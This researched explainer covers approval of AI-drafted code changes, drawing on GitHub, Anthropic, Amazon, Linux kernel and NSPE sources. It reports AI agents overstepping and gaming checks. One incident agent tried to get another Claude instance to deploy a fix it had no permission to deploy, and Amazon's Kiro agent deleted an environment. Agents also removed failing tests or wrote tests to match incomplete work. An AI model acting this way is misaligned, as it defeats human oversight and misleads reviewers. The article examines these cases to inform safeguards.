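# Who approves engineering work drafted by AI, and how reviewers' feedback becomes automated checks

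## How engineering changes are reviewed and approved

In most branches of engineering, someone other than the author reviews a change before it takes effect. A change is one proposed modification to a technical product, and may take the form of a drawing, a load calculation or an edit to a program. The practice is best documented in software. Michael Fagan formalised code inspection at IBM in 1976 as a series of long meetings in which a group went through a program line by line. Many organisations later moved to a lighter routine in which a colleague reads the edit in an online tool and leaves comments.

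That routine developed when people wrote the code. Much of the writing is now done by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code and run tools with little step-by-step direction. Clinton, deputy security chief at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Several parts of the old routine work differently when the author is a program, as a small example shows.

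### One change from request to release

Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to filter their past orders by date. A developer describes the feature to a coding agent in a few sentences. The agent reads the project's files, edits some of them and opens a pull request, a code change submitted for review before it joins the main version. The pull request shows every line the agent added or removed.

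Next, most teams use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software and runs automated tests on each new version of a pull request. On GitHub, a widely used platform for hosting code, CI jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets. When GitHub's own AI agent, Copilot, submits a change, the jobs therefore don't run by default until someone has inspected the change and clicked a button to start them, according to GitHub's documentation. Passing the tests is also only useful evidence if the tests are sound. GitHub's guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, warns that some agents get past failing tests by removing them or skipping a step, and it advises reviewers to block any change that weakens CI.

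A reviewer then reads the code and notices that the agent wrote its own function for converting times to the customer's time zone, although the project already has one. According to the same guide, agents often duplicate code this way because they copy a pattern they find without checking whether a shared function exists. She leaves a comment on the line. A review agent, an AI system that examines a change and reports problems, may have already left its own comments. A colleague can have Copilot make the correction by mentioning it in a comment and telling it to address the remark or fix a failing test, as in GitHub's *Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests* (2026). The agent then submits a new version.

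Once the reviewer is satisfied, she records her approval, which lets the change proceed. The platform then checks the change against its merge gate, the conditions it enforces before a merge, such as an approval and passing tests. Merging adds the change to a shared version of the code. After release, the engineer on call receives an alert if the new filter brings down the orders page for a customer with ten thousand orders. The quickest remedy is often a revert, which removes a merged change that caused harm or was wrong.

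### Five roles that used to overlap

On a team without agents, one developer would typically write the filter, a second would read and approve it, the first would merge it, and either might be on call that night. The two developers shared five roles: drafting the change, assessing it, approving it, merging it and answering for the result. Agents can now perform the first four, though under different conditions.

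AI drafting of engineering changes is now settled practice, and records have begun to reflect it. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) reports that automatic release notes used to credit only Copilot for the pull requests it opened. Since June 2026, they have named the developer who asked for the work, "with" Copilot. This links a person to the change, but GitHub presents it as recognition for the developer, and it does not make the developer liable for anything.

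Agents also review changes. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that sends several specialised agents through a pull request and posts their findings as comments on the relevant lines, without approving or blocking the pull request. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests that bots write, including those of its own coding agent, so Copilot can both draft a change and review it.

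Approval is the latest addition to Copilot's code reviews. Every review now includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready, but that opinion alone doesn't affect whether the pull request can be merged. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and any new commit (a saved set of edits) cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

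Separation of duties means that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. An older GitHub rule applies this principle to the person who gave the agent its task. A developer who asks Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the requirement, so someone else must supply one. GitHub in effect treats the requester as a co-author. Where administrators have switched on the new feature, GitHub treats Copilot's approving review like a teammate's. How independent that review is depends on how far the drafting and reviewing agents tend to miss the same problems.

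Executing the merge takes the least judgment and needs no AI. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a setting that merges a change as soon as all required reviews and checks have passed. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can do the same from a developer's desktop and can try to fix failing checks first. At Anthropic, an internal agent merges more than half of all code while engineers are "owning final approval", in Clinton's phrase. Clinton also describes automated approvals. The company logs these and people review a sample weighted by risk, so owning the approval cannot always mean that a person read the change first.

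Agents can do much of an on-call engineer's work. When an alert fires at Anthropic, Claude reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes the incident report and sometimes writes the fix, but it has no permission to deploy that fix. Clinton recounts that after one model upgrade, the incident agent, on its own initiative, contacted a second Claude instance over the company's chat system and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt. He concludes that a company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on the agent's instructions.

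But diagnosing a failure is different from being accountable for it. A person can lose a job or a licence over a bad decision, and a company can pay damages, but an agent can do neither. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, the software engineer and author Addy Osmani (2026) quotes an old line from IBM training material, "A computer can never be held accountable", and argues that a human should take responsibility however much of the work AI did. There is little dissent about this. Even *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues that agents have made mandatory human review redundant, keeps human approval for regulated code where the law requires a named person to be accountable.

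Licensed engineering deliberately ties approval to accountability. A named person who gives a sign-off accepts responsibility for the work, and an engineer who seals a drawing must have had responsible charge of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision. Clicking "approve" in a code review tool has no such fixed meaning, since the reviewer may have read the change closely for an hour or only glanced at a list of passed checks.

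### What review is for

Whether an agent can take over the reviewer's role depends on what the reviewer contributes. The usual historical source on this is Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17 developers as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

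Managers and programmers most often gave finding defects as the reason for code review, with 44% of each group ranking it first. But only 14% of the review comments (78 of 570) concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors such as a missed corner case. Comments on readability, unused code and better coding practice were twice as common, at 29%. Bacchelli and Bird considered that the changes may have contained few serious defects, but they preferred the explanation that reviewers often did not understand the change well enough to find any. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Counting comments is a rough measure, though, since one comment about a security hole can be worth more than fifty about naming.

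The second purpose is to spread knowledge of the system. All but one of the interviewees brought this up unprompted. A developer who reviews a change learns how that part of the product works, and the author learns the team's conventions from the comments. One developer added his whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everybody would hear of the change before it went in. Managers wanted to prevent anyone from changing the product in secret, and one wanted a "backup developer" for each area that only one or two people understood. The evidence is mostly what people told the researchers. Only 12 of the comments passed on knowledge explicitly, and only 8% of programmers ranked spreading knowledge as their first reason for reviewing.

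Agents make this second purpose harder to achieve than the first. If one agent drafts the order filter and another reviews it, the change may be free of faults even though no person at the shop knows how it works. Osmani asks how an on-call engineer is supposed to debug such code at two in the morning when its author cannot explain it. Monperrus answers that an agent can write an explanation at the time of the merge, with more detail than a busy colleague's hurried comment. He concedes a real risk that teams will lose the informal conversations that spread unwritten knowledge, and proposes pair programming and mentorship to replace them. They disagree about whether a written explanation can replace a colleague who already understands the code. It probably can for a routine fault, but during an outage someone first has to know which explanation to look for.

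### The plan, the permission prompt and the finished change

An agent may need a person's consent before, during and after its work. Some agents first present a plan, a description of what they intend to do, and wait for agreement. In the shop example, the developer could reject a plan that adds a new database table for something the existing one can handle, and doing so would take a minute. During the work, an agent may show a permission prompt, a request that a person allow one action. In the manual mode described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Once the change is finished, the agent needs consent again at the pull request.

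Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reads the low rejection rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex, but grants that most of the commands were probably harmless. The gap between the two rates is consistent with either explanation. A plan also gives users far more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder.

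In August 2026 the company made an automatic mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, judges each action, replacing most requests for the user's approval. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro, two companies that use the mode, still receive finished pull requests to review.

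Approval at one point is little evidence that the work would pass at the others. A developer who allows an agent to run a command has judged the command safe on that machine, but has not judged whether the date filter handles time zones correctly. The importance of each point can also change. Clinton observes that Anthropic's security reviews of project designs used to save months of rework, but matter less as a gate now that agents can build several prototypes of a major feature within hours.

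### Why an agent does not remember a correction

The reviewer in the example told the author to use the shared time function. A human colleague would probably remember that next month, but a coding agent will not unless someone stores the correction where the agent will find it. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text available to the model while it works, and by default only what has been saved to files carries over from earlier conversations. GitHub says Copilot keeps the context of earlier sessions on the same pull request, so a correction can survive several rounds of revision and still be missing from the next task.

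Claude Code also writes notes for itself when a user corrects it. Claude chooses what to note, and the notes stay on one machine, so they do not reach colleagues' agents. For the whole team to benefit, someone has to restate the correction as a rule for later changes, such as "convert times only with the shared function". This rule can go in three places.

The simplest is an instruction file, a text file in the project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads before it starts work. Anthropic advises users to add to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a review catches something Claude should have known about the codebase. Anthropic treats the file as context and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or contradictory. It recommends keeping the file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence.

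A team can also add the rule to those that a review agent reads. Anthropic's review service looks in a file named REVIEW.md or CLAUDE.md for what to flag. After one agent drafts the change, a second agent checks it against the rule and comments if it finds a violation. The result still depends on how a model interprets the rule and the code.

An executable check removes that dependence. It is a program, such as a test or a linter (a tool that scans source code for forbidden patterns), that determines without human or AI judgment whether a change breaks a rule. For the shop, a linter could reject any file outside the shared module that converts times directly, and the merge gate would hold the pull request until the agent fixed the file. Claude Code has a related feature called a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work regardless of the model's output. However, someone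 must express the rule in terms a program can evaluate, which is easy for a forbidden function call and very hard for "do not confuse customers about refunds".

### Three views on who should approve

The first view, which Osmani holds for teams, is that a named person should examine, approve and answer for every change. The second is that people should approve only changes risky enough to need it. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes this approach at Vercel, a web-hosting company, where a classifier always sends changes to payments, authentication or infrastructure to a person and lets low-risk changes qualify for automatic approval. The third, which Monperrus supports, is that review agents should approve the great majority of changes, while people write the requirements the agents follow and step in for high-risk, novel or regulated work.

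## The case for a named person examining and owning every change

Osmani wants a person to take responsibility for each change, however much of it an agent wrote. Those who share his view generally expect that person to be competent in the field, understand the work well enough to explain it, and have had the power to stop it. They add that an agent can explain a design fluently but can't bear the consequences if the design fails, because nobody can discipline or sue an agent.

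In Photoroom's *Senior Claude Reviewer Is Not a Good Use of Engineering Talent*, Marek Zaremba-Pike, the photo-editing company's head of backend, says the owner of a change must understand why it exists, how it might fail and how to undo it. The owner must also be able to explain it without pointing at the agent, and debug it when it breaks. Zaremba-Pike imagines an incident after a non-engineer requested a feature, an agent wrote it, an engineer approved it and the tests passed. The requester did not choose the implementation, and the engineer did not shape the approach, so each can blame someone else. He doubts that many companies are ready to tell a customer or a regulator that "the workflow" was responsible. He cares less about punishment than about making sure feedback about a failure reaches someone who can change the system.

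The contracts that AI companies offer also leave most of the loss with the customer. The software developer James Randall, in *Someone still has to sign it*, points out that several large providers will defend customers accused of using copied code, within conditions and caps, but none will pay for a generated change that brings down a customer's production system. Randall attributes the difference to pricing. A provider can estimate the cost of copyright claims, but the damage from a defect depends on the customer's business and has no natural limit.

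That argument establishes only that the company is liable. A court can order a company to pay damages without anyone identifying the engineer who approved a particular line, and Zaremba-Pike himself accepts that a team may be responsible. A stronger reason to put one person's name on each change is that somebody has to explain the decision and then fix any problems it caused.

Some reviewers already look for a named owner. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each one matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of respondents when the author was an AI system and for 14.6% when it was a person. If some doubt remained unresolved, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written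 changes, respondents put less weight on the author's track record and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent. These answers are self-reported, and about seven in ten respondents did not name unclear ownership as a reason to pause, even for AI-written changes. For those who did, a known owner is probably useful because they can ask that person to back up the pull request's claims.

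### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon appeared to have adopted a strict version of this view. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president in the retail business, had said in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The note was for a normally optional weekly meeting that Treadwell had asked staff to attend after a run of outages. In one of them, a faulty code deployment took the website and shopping app down for nearly six hours. The note, which the newspaper had seen, described a "trend of incidents" and included "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, as a contributing factor.

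Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four high-severity incidents in a single week. She also wrote that the Financial Times, which had viewed two versions of the document, claimed someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

Amazon disputed most of this. In a reply that the newsletter Last Week in AWS dates to 11 March, it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It said that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's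 sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

Some coverage nonetheless reports the sign-off rule as fact, including The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which omits the denial. The two accounts could both be accurate if the note contained a plan that Amazon never put into force, but neither side has said so. Amazon is therefore a better example of a company under pressure to decide where people should intervene than of one that requires senior sign-off for AI-assisted work.

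Amazon's documented responses depended more on what a change could damage than on whether AI had helped to write it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary restrictions on roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect ordering, payments and other parts of the customer experience. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, quotes Treadwell calling the restrictions "controlled friction". They are closer to the view that people should intervene where the risk calls for it than to a rule for every AI-assisted change.

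In an earlier incident, in December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system, and the agent deleted and recreated the environment. A tool customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Amazon told the newspaper that this was an extremely limited event in parts of mainland China. As The Stack reports, the company blamed an engineer's overly broad access permissions rather than the agent's autonomy, and then made peer review mandatory for production access. It did not explain who counts as a peer.

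The Kiro incident supports the case for a named approver more strongly than the wiki incident does. In the wiki incident, according to Amazon, a person was already making the decisions and trusted bad advice. A senior colleague would have prevented it only if she had known that the page was out of date, which seniority does not guarantee. In the Kiro incident, a second person with the power to refuse access could have done so before the agent deleted anything.

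### What open-source projects ask of contributors

An open-source project has fewer ways to discipline contributors, many of whom are strangers to its maintainers. But the maintainers decide what enters the code, so they can make acceptance depend on what the submitter discloses and understands.

The Linux kernel has the most detailed rules. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, as worded in November 2026, forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line to a change. Contributors use that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short declaration that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The stated reason is that only humans can legally make this declaration. The human submitter must also review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant may look for a bug, write a fix and test it, but it must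 tell the submitter what it could not test and must never send anything itself.

The certificate covers where code came from, not whether it works. The signature originally had this narrower legal purpose, and the kernel developers have added an engineering duty to review the code and answer for it.

Under a second document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should disclose when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution. They can name the tools, include the prompts, mark the affected parts and describe the testing. Spelling corrections, automatic completion and mechanical renaming are exempt. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Each maintainer decides how to treat tool-generated work, and may handle it like any other contribution, ask for extra tests, give it lower priority or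 reject it outright.

Until autumn 2026 contributors also had to mark AI-assisted changes with an Assisted-by tag. The policy requiring this shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. In July 2026 the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed removing the tag. He argued that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information. Another kernel developer, Laurent Pinchart (2026), replied that the guidelines on generated content still asked for disclosure, and that any revision should keep a reminder of this. By September the developers had replaced the product name in the tag with "LLM", for large language model, according to that month's version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. The November version doesn't include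 the tag.

Low compliance was the main reason the Linux kernel dropped its tag for disclosing AI use. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* cites a count by the Linux news site LWN, which found the tag on 1,884 of a record 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%. LWN considers the real share of AI-assisted work much higher. At the kernel's Maintainers Summit on 8 October, the maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, while others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. The maintainers at the summit agreed to abandon the tag and suggested that contributors use a patch's cover letter, the message that introduces it, to explain how they made the patch.

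Pinchart wanted to replace the tag with another way of disclosing AI use. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that contributors should understand their code whatever tools they used, and sarcastically advised Pinchart to give up compilers. The proposal left the guidelines on generated content unchanged, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, so the kernel still expects disclosure, but no longer in a form that a program can easily count.

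It's also uncertain how much a label helps a reviewer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label made no statistically supported difference, though developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. But in a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues with 28 participants, developers who knew a language model had written the code inspected and repaired it differently. Neither experiment tested the kernel's situation, in which a maintainer can ask the contributor questions.

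According to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026), the developers of Mesa, an open-source graphics project, also began insisting that contributors understand any generated code they submit after a bad experience with such code. NetBSD, another open-source operating system, has banned AI-generated code altogether since 2024, and the computer maker System76 has banned AI content from its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

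The three policies differ in what they require of a contributor. Under the kernel's policy, she must explain how she made the change, be able to defend it, and take responsibility for it. Under Mesa's, the deciding factor is whether she understands the change. Under NetBSD's, her understanding makes no difference if a model wrote the code.

A ban spares maintainers from judging code that contributors admit was generated, and it avoids the open legal question of whether such code respects the licences of the model's training material. Like the kernel's tag, however, a ban depends on contributors' honesty. People who send low-quality AI submissions do not label them, as Torvalds argued in January 2026 when he objected to a proposed passage on such submissions, and they would not disclose them to NetBSD either.

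Requiring contributors to understand their changes is practical because a maintainer can test whether they do. If a contributor can't explain why a function takes a lock, the maintainer has a reason to reject the patch without having to prove that a model wrote it. The test works less well when the contributor passes the question to a model and sends back its reply. Kernel developers already joke that bots are talking to bots, according to the iXBT article.

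### Responsible charge in licensed engineering

Engineers who seal drawings for bridges or water systems work under an older and stricter idea of ownership. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process "from conception to completion". The licensed engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or have supervisory direction and control over the people who do. Reviewing documents after others have prepared them, without having helped develop the design, does not meet the definition.

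The society's Board of Ethical Review applied it to AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2). In the opinion, a client asked Engineer A, an experienced and licensed environmental engineer, for a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site Engineer A had observed for more than a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for modifying the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to check the drafts had just retired. Engineer A used AI software for both jobs, although the drafting tool was new to the market and Engineer A had never used it before.

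For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information and refined the result with a few prompts. Engineer A then reviewed it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching the web to make sure that the phrasing did not match existing text, and adjusting some of the wording. Engineer A sealed the report and sent it to the client, marked as a draft. Engineer A gave the plans' AI-generated layouts and specifications only a cursory review, changing some elements to suit the site. Engineer A did not mention AI in either submission.

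The client found the report satisfactory apart from small edits, but said it seemed to have two authors, because the introduction was much more polished than the data analysis. The plans were worse, because some dimensions did not line up and they lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The Board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the text as carefully as an intern's draft, so the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had entered the client's private information into an open AI interface with no sign of the client's permission. The Board considered this equivalent to publishing the information. The report also lacked the technical citations it needed.

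On the plans, the Board found that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the AI drafting tool and its output before sealing and delivering the work. It did not object to the use of the tool itself. The missing safety features and misaligned dimensions were evidence of insufficient review. In the Board's opinion, AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

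The Board relied on two earlier cases about computers. In Case 90-6, it had allowed engineers to seal documents made with a computer-aided drafting system if they had prepared the documents themselves or directed those who did. In Case 98-3, an engineer had bought a CD-ROM that promised point-and-click design of any construction project, and had offered design services in a field where he or she had no experience. The Board had found this unethical because the engineer lacked competence. Engineer A was competent but went wrong by not applying that competence to the plans. Engineer A would therefore have satisfied a rule that only required the approver to hold the right licence or job title.

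The Board also expects an engineer who uses AI to set guidelines and constraints for the solution, as she would for an intern. She should then consider and challenge the result, make sure she understands it, and accept it only when it meets her own standards and the profession's.

The opinion leaves two points unsettled. First, the Board argued in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents so much that Engineer A should have disclosed it, under the duty to give credit for engineering work. But it concluded that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, and only encouraged them to consider doing so. Second, Engineer A checked the report after the software had drafted it, and the Board still found enough direction and control. That may be because Engineer A had assembled the material, written the prompts and known the site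 for over a year, but the Board did not say how much involvement before drafting is enough.

Taken literally, the NSPE definition would disqualify many code reviewers. A developer who first sees a change as a finished pull request has not been in responsible charge of it, however carefully she reads it. The colleague who gave the agent its task comes much closer to meeting the definition, but GitHub does not count that colleague's approval when Copilot wrote the change. In licensed engineering, the person who directed the work signs it because they know it best. Separation of duties requires someone else to approve it, because the person who directed it may overlook its faults or have a reason to hide them. The kernel's procedure accommodates both approaches, since the submitter signs off and a maintainer decides whether to accept the change.

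Standards from outside the United States also contain both ideas. ISO 27001, an information-security standard from the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, includes controls on separation of duties and on how organisations manage changes. Randall explains that its auditors sample change tickets, test results, evidence of approval, and access settings that prove the author of a change did not release it alone. They don't ask whether a person or a model typed the code, but they expect a named, answerable person behind it and a different person behind the approval. An agent that acts through a person's account can leave much the same record. Randall says the international standards for medical-device software (IEC 62304) and road vehicles (ISO 26262) go further, calling for a trace from each requirement through the code to its test, with named responsible engineers at every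 step. He cautions that he does not work under either standard.

### Blame without control

Many engineers accept all of this but object to how companies are likely to apply it. They argue that an engineer who only approves finished work takes the blame for decisions she had no part in. By the time a pull request exists, a person or an AI has already decided where the feature belongs and which existing component to stretch to accommodate it. At that stage, as Photoroom's Zaremba-Pike puts it, "you are not doing design, you are doing damage control". The engineer can still reject the change, but the code is written, the tests pass and colleagues are waiting.

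Randall also argues that an approver who did not write a change and can't fully verify it takes the blame if it fails and gains nothing if it works. He expects the task to fall, over time, to whoever is least able to refuse it. Requiring a senior signer, as in the rule the Financial Times attributed to Amazon, would make this less likely, since senior engineers can more easily say no. But it would also take experienced engineers away from building, and Randall thinks reviewers lose their judgment unless they keep working on the part of the system they review.

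He also uses this to question his own argument that auditors have never cared who wrote the code, only whether an accountable person approved it. An approver's signature may have meant something partly because she had worked on the neighbouring code and could sense when a change was wrong. If agents write that code too, she may keep her formal authority but gradually lose the knowledge that made it useful. That loss would matter even if she read every line, and reviewers often do not.

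Zaremba-Pike proposes starting the sign-off with the plan. The accountable engineer decides whether a request is ready for implementation, chooses the technical approach and tells the agent what to leave alone. The agent may draft the approach, propose tests or challenge her assumptions. Once she has decided, the agent writes the code, and she reviews it against the approach she helped define.

In the online shop, the engineer would have told the agent to use the project's shared time function before it wrote its own. She might also have asked how the date filter would cope with a customer who has ten thousand orders. Zaremba-Pike gives a real example from Photoroom, where software that connects the company's web application to a data store was not closing its connections. An agent tried to rewrite the whole component, but the engineers chose more frequent restarts of the processes that held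 the connections. He admits some readers may prefer the agent's solution. The choice depends on how much change the team will accept, and it takes far less work to make before anyone has rewritten the component.

He expects agents to improve at design, and thinks they sometimes already do it better than a tired or rushed engineer. Somebody would still have to own the decision to adopt an agent's design. His position is weaker than it first looks, because an engineer who routinely accepts an agent's designs on trust has no more control than one who routinely accepts its code.

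Photoroom has published no figures on whether changes that engineers shape in advance fail less often, and Zaremba-Pike says his team is still exploring the approach. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which is consistent with his view that people exercise more choice before the work begins, but this doesn't show whether those users improved the plans.

Someone who approves a plan still needs to check the result. Randall has seen agents ignore part of a specification and then write tests that matched what they had built, so everything passed. A reviewer who had approved the specification and then relied on the tests would have missed the omission. Randall suggests settling the requirements before the agent starts and checking the finished work against them, using criteria the agent has not seen.

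Early involvement also makes the owner somewhat less independent, because an engineer who helped choose an approach is less likely to notice that it was a mistake. Where a team enforces separation of duties, a second person has to approve the change, and she first sees it as a finished pull request unless she also took part in the planning. Two informed people for each change is a lot to ask of a team whose agents open dozens of pull requests a day. Zaremba-Pike reserves early involvement for "meaningful changes to important systems" and exempts very small changes, prototypes, internal tools and safe experiments.

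## The case for matching human approval to the risk of the change

By allowing exemptions, Zaremba-Pike concedes that some changes need less of an engineer's attention than others. People who want approval to follow risk apply the same reasoning to all review. A reviewer can read only so much code carefully in a day, and one who spends the morning on spelling corrections has less attention left for a change to customer passwords that afternoon. A team should therefore reserve its reviewers for changes where a mistake would do serious harm, be hard to notice or be hard to undo, and leave the rest to automated checks.

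The usual routine dates from a time when writing code was the slow part. Fiona Fung, director of engineering for Claude Code, explained in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that teams built their processes around the cost of engineers' time. With agents, reading the code has become the slow part. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer at the company tripled in a year and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. According to Techzine's *Claude Code gets tool for checking code*, 16% of Anthropic's pull requests drew substantial comments before review agents joined in, and 54% did afterwards. In effect, reviewers were already giving some changes less attention than others, but based on how busy they were rather than on what a change could break.

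The Claude Code team now deliberately limits its use of human approval. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) argues that whether a human read the code is a poor guide to safety. The team prefers to ask what could go wrong with a change and which human or automated check should catch it. Osmani, one of Wang's two co-authors, also wants a human to take responsibility for every change. These positions are compatible only if people can take responsibility for code they have not read.

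### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, and most review happens before a pull request exists. The engineer gives Claude something to run or compare, such as the tests, a build or a screenshot of the intended design, and asks to see the output. A second agent then reviews the edits in a fresh context, without the first agent's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that results are two to three times better when Claude can check its own work, according to *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, @IT's Japanese summary of Wang's post.

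Once the pull request is open, CI runs the linter, the tests and the build, and any failure blocks the merge. Several review agents look for bugs in parallel, comparing the edits with the rest of the code and with the stated purpose of the change. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only the findings with enough support. A separate automated review looks for security problems. On the Claude Code team, unlike in Anthropic's commercial review service, an open finding from either review blocks the merge until the author fixes the problem or closes the thread and gives a reason.

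When an agent writes the code, it acts on every review comment, so even trivial ones trigger another round of review. One pull request for an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds overnight. The team checked the history of the lines that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was largely finding old problems a few at a time.

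The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, according to @IT. Fewer rounds are an improvement only if the reviewer still finds as many bugs, so the team tests it every day on past pull requests that caused incidents or needed a revert. Engineers who know the code have confirmed each bug in those pull requests.

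A classifier then analyzes the change and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two. Next, a merge queue applies the change to the latest main version of the code and repeats the checks. This catches pull requests that pass separately but fail together, for example when one renames a shared function and another adds a call to the old name.

New behaviour usually reaches Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. It then goes to users who have chosen the "latest" version, and finally to those on the "stable" one. The author and that week's on-call engineer watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, release a fix or revert the change. After an incident, the team asks which layer should have caught the problem.

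### Three changes taken through the tiers

@IT gives these examples of the classifier's three tiers:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
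| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

If the online shop adopted the same tiers, no person would need to approve an agent's correction of a misspelled word on the help page. A mistake there would do little harm, any visitor could see it, and the shop could undo it in a minute. But the classifier can't rely on file type alone. An instruction file such as AGENTS.md looks like documentation, but a wrong word in it could affect every later change that an agent writes.

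The date filter for past orders would also fall into the low tier if the agent added it behind a flag that was switched off. If the agent also rewrote the code that loads the existing orders page, a mistake could affect customers even with the flag off, and the shop should treat the work as an ordinary product change with one approver. Even a pure addition becomes risky when someone turns the flag on. Employees trying out the filter would probably not have ten thousand past orders, so they would miss the slow page. A gradual release would expose fewer customers to it, and the shop could switch the filter off while an engineer investigated.

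The third change is meant to give support staff access to customers' orders. The agent edits one line of the permissions code and mistakenly grants access to everyone with an account. The pages still load and no alert fires. Reverting the edit would block further access, but it could not undo the exposure of the home addresses that strangers had already read. The table's examples do not include access rights, but a change whose errors are this hard to notice and undo belongs in the high tier, with two approvers.

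The size of an edit would not indicate its risk. Techzine describes a one-line change at Anthropic that looked routine but would have broken a service's authentication.

### When the classifier is wrong

If the classifier puts the permissions change in the low tier, nobody has to review it before the merge. The Claude Code team has two direct safeguards against this. A second classifier checks whether a change should get human review even when its tier doesn't require it. Changes to some parts of the code, including billing, the automatic updater and the CI files, always require human review, according to paddo. This fixed list protects only the files that someone thought to include, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of each change.

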